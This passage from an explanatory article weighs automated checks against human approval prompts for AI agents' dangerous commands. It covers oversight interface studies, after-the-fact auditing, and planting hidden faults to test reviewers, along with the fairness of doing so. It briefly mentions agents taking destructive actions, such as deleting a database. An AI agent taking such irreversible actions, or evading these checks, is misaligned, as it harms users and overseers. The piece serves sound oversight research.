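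Anthropic still needs to measure how often its check blocks safe commands and how well it handles dangers its designers didn't anticipate. To compare the harm under manual and automated approval fairly, it would have to assign users to one or the other at random. It also needs to measure whether people catch what the software lets through, which they rarely did in its test. They may get worse at this with less practice.

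Mitchell and colleagues have more left to prove, at least for dangerous commands. Their position paper reports no experiment of its own. Tripling the testers' hit rate through redesign would raise it only to about 41%, less than half the automated check's. Supporters of redesign need to show that it helps people catch more faults without many more false alarms, and that the improvement lasts. Ease of use isn't enough. For example, the display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested helped people find errors faster but not more accurately.

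An interface designed around what overseers say they want would still need testing with known errors. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) describe four workshops in which experts in psychology or computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's weak points or reviewing borderline grades. Some also liked to focus on answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which may keep people motivated but seems a poor way to find serious mistakes.

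Removing approval prompts doesn't remove every human check. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) identifies three key oversight practices: auditing afterwards, monitoring in real time and steering. Auditing afterwards works well for a badly written report, which someone can still correct, but it comes too late for a deleted database with no backup.

For clearly dangerous commands, the current evidence favours the automated check. There is no comparable evidence on subtler questions, such as whether an agent has misunderstood what its user wants, and a human reviewer may be much more useful there.

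### Hidden tests and fairness to workers

Finding out which side is right requires testing people, partly without their knowledge. Mitchell and colleagues warn that tracking overseers' behaviour is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the data to evaluate performance. Manheim notes that secret measures are harder to game but can seem unfair and reduce trust, and that the law sometimes requires openness. Measures also tend to become less secret over time as people work out what earns a reward, and managers whose own results depend on the scores may be tempted to cheat.

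One compromise is to follow school exams, where pupils know the subject but not the questions. Manheim notes that pupils would have no motivation to study if they didn't know the subject. An employer could likewise tell reviewers that it plants faults, roughly how often, who sees the results and what happens after a low score, and keep only the choice of cases secret. Reviewers should also be able to see the faults they missed and dispute any that were debatable. The drawback is that the employer then needs a steady supply of new faults.

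Manheim also suggests choosing the weights on different measures at random, or after the work is done, so that people can't know which measure to aim for. He acknowledges that both methods can seem unfair. They would be very hard to justify to someone whose job was at stake, but are more acceptable when the results decide only which part of a team's work gets an extra audit.

Small tests can also be unfair to individuals. Suppose the database company suspends the approval authority of any reviewer who catches 60% or less of the planted faults. With only 20 faults, someone who normally catches 80% has about a 3% chance of being suspended through bad luck. If the company tested twelve such reviewers every quarter, it would wrongly suspend one or two people a year. With 62 faults per test, it would almost never wrongly suspend anyone.
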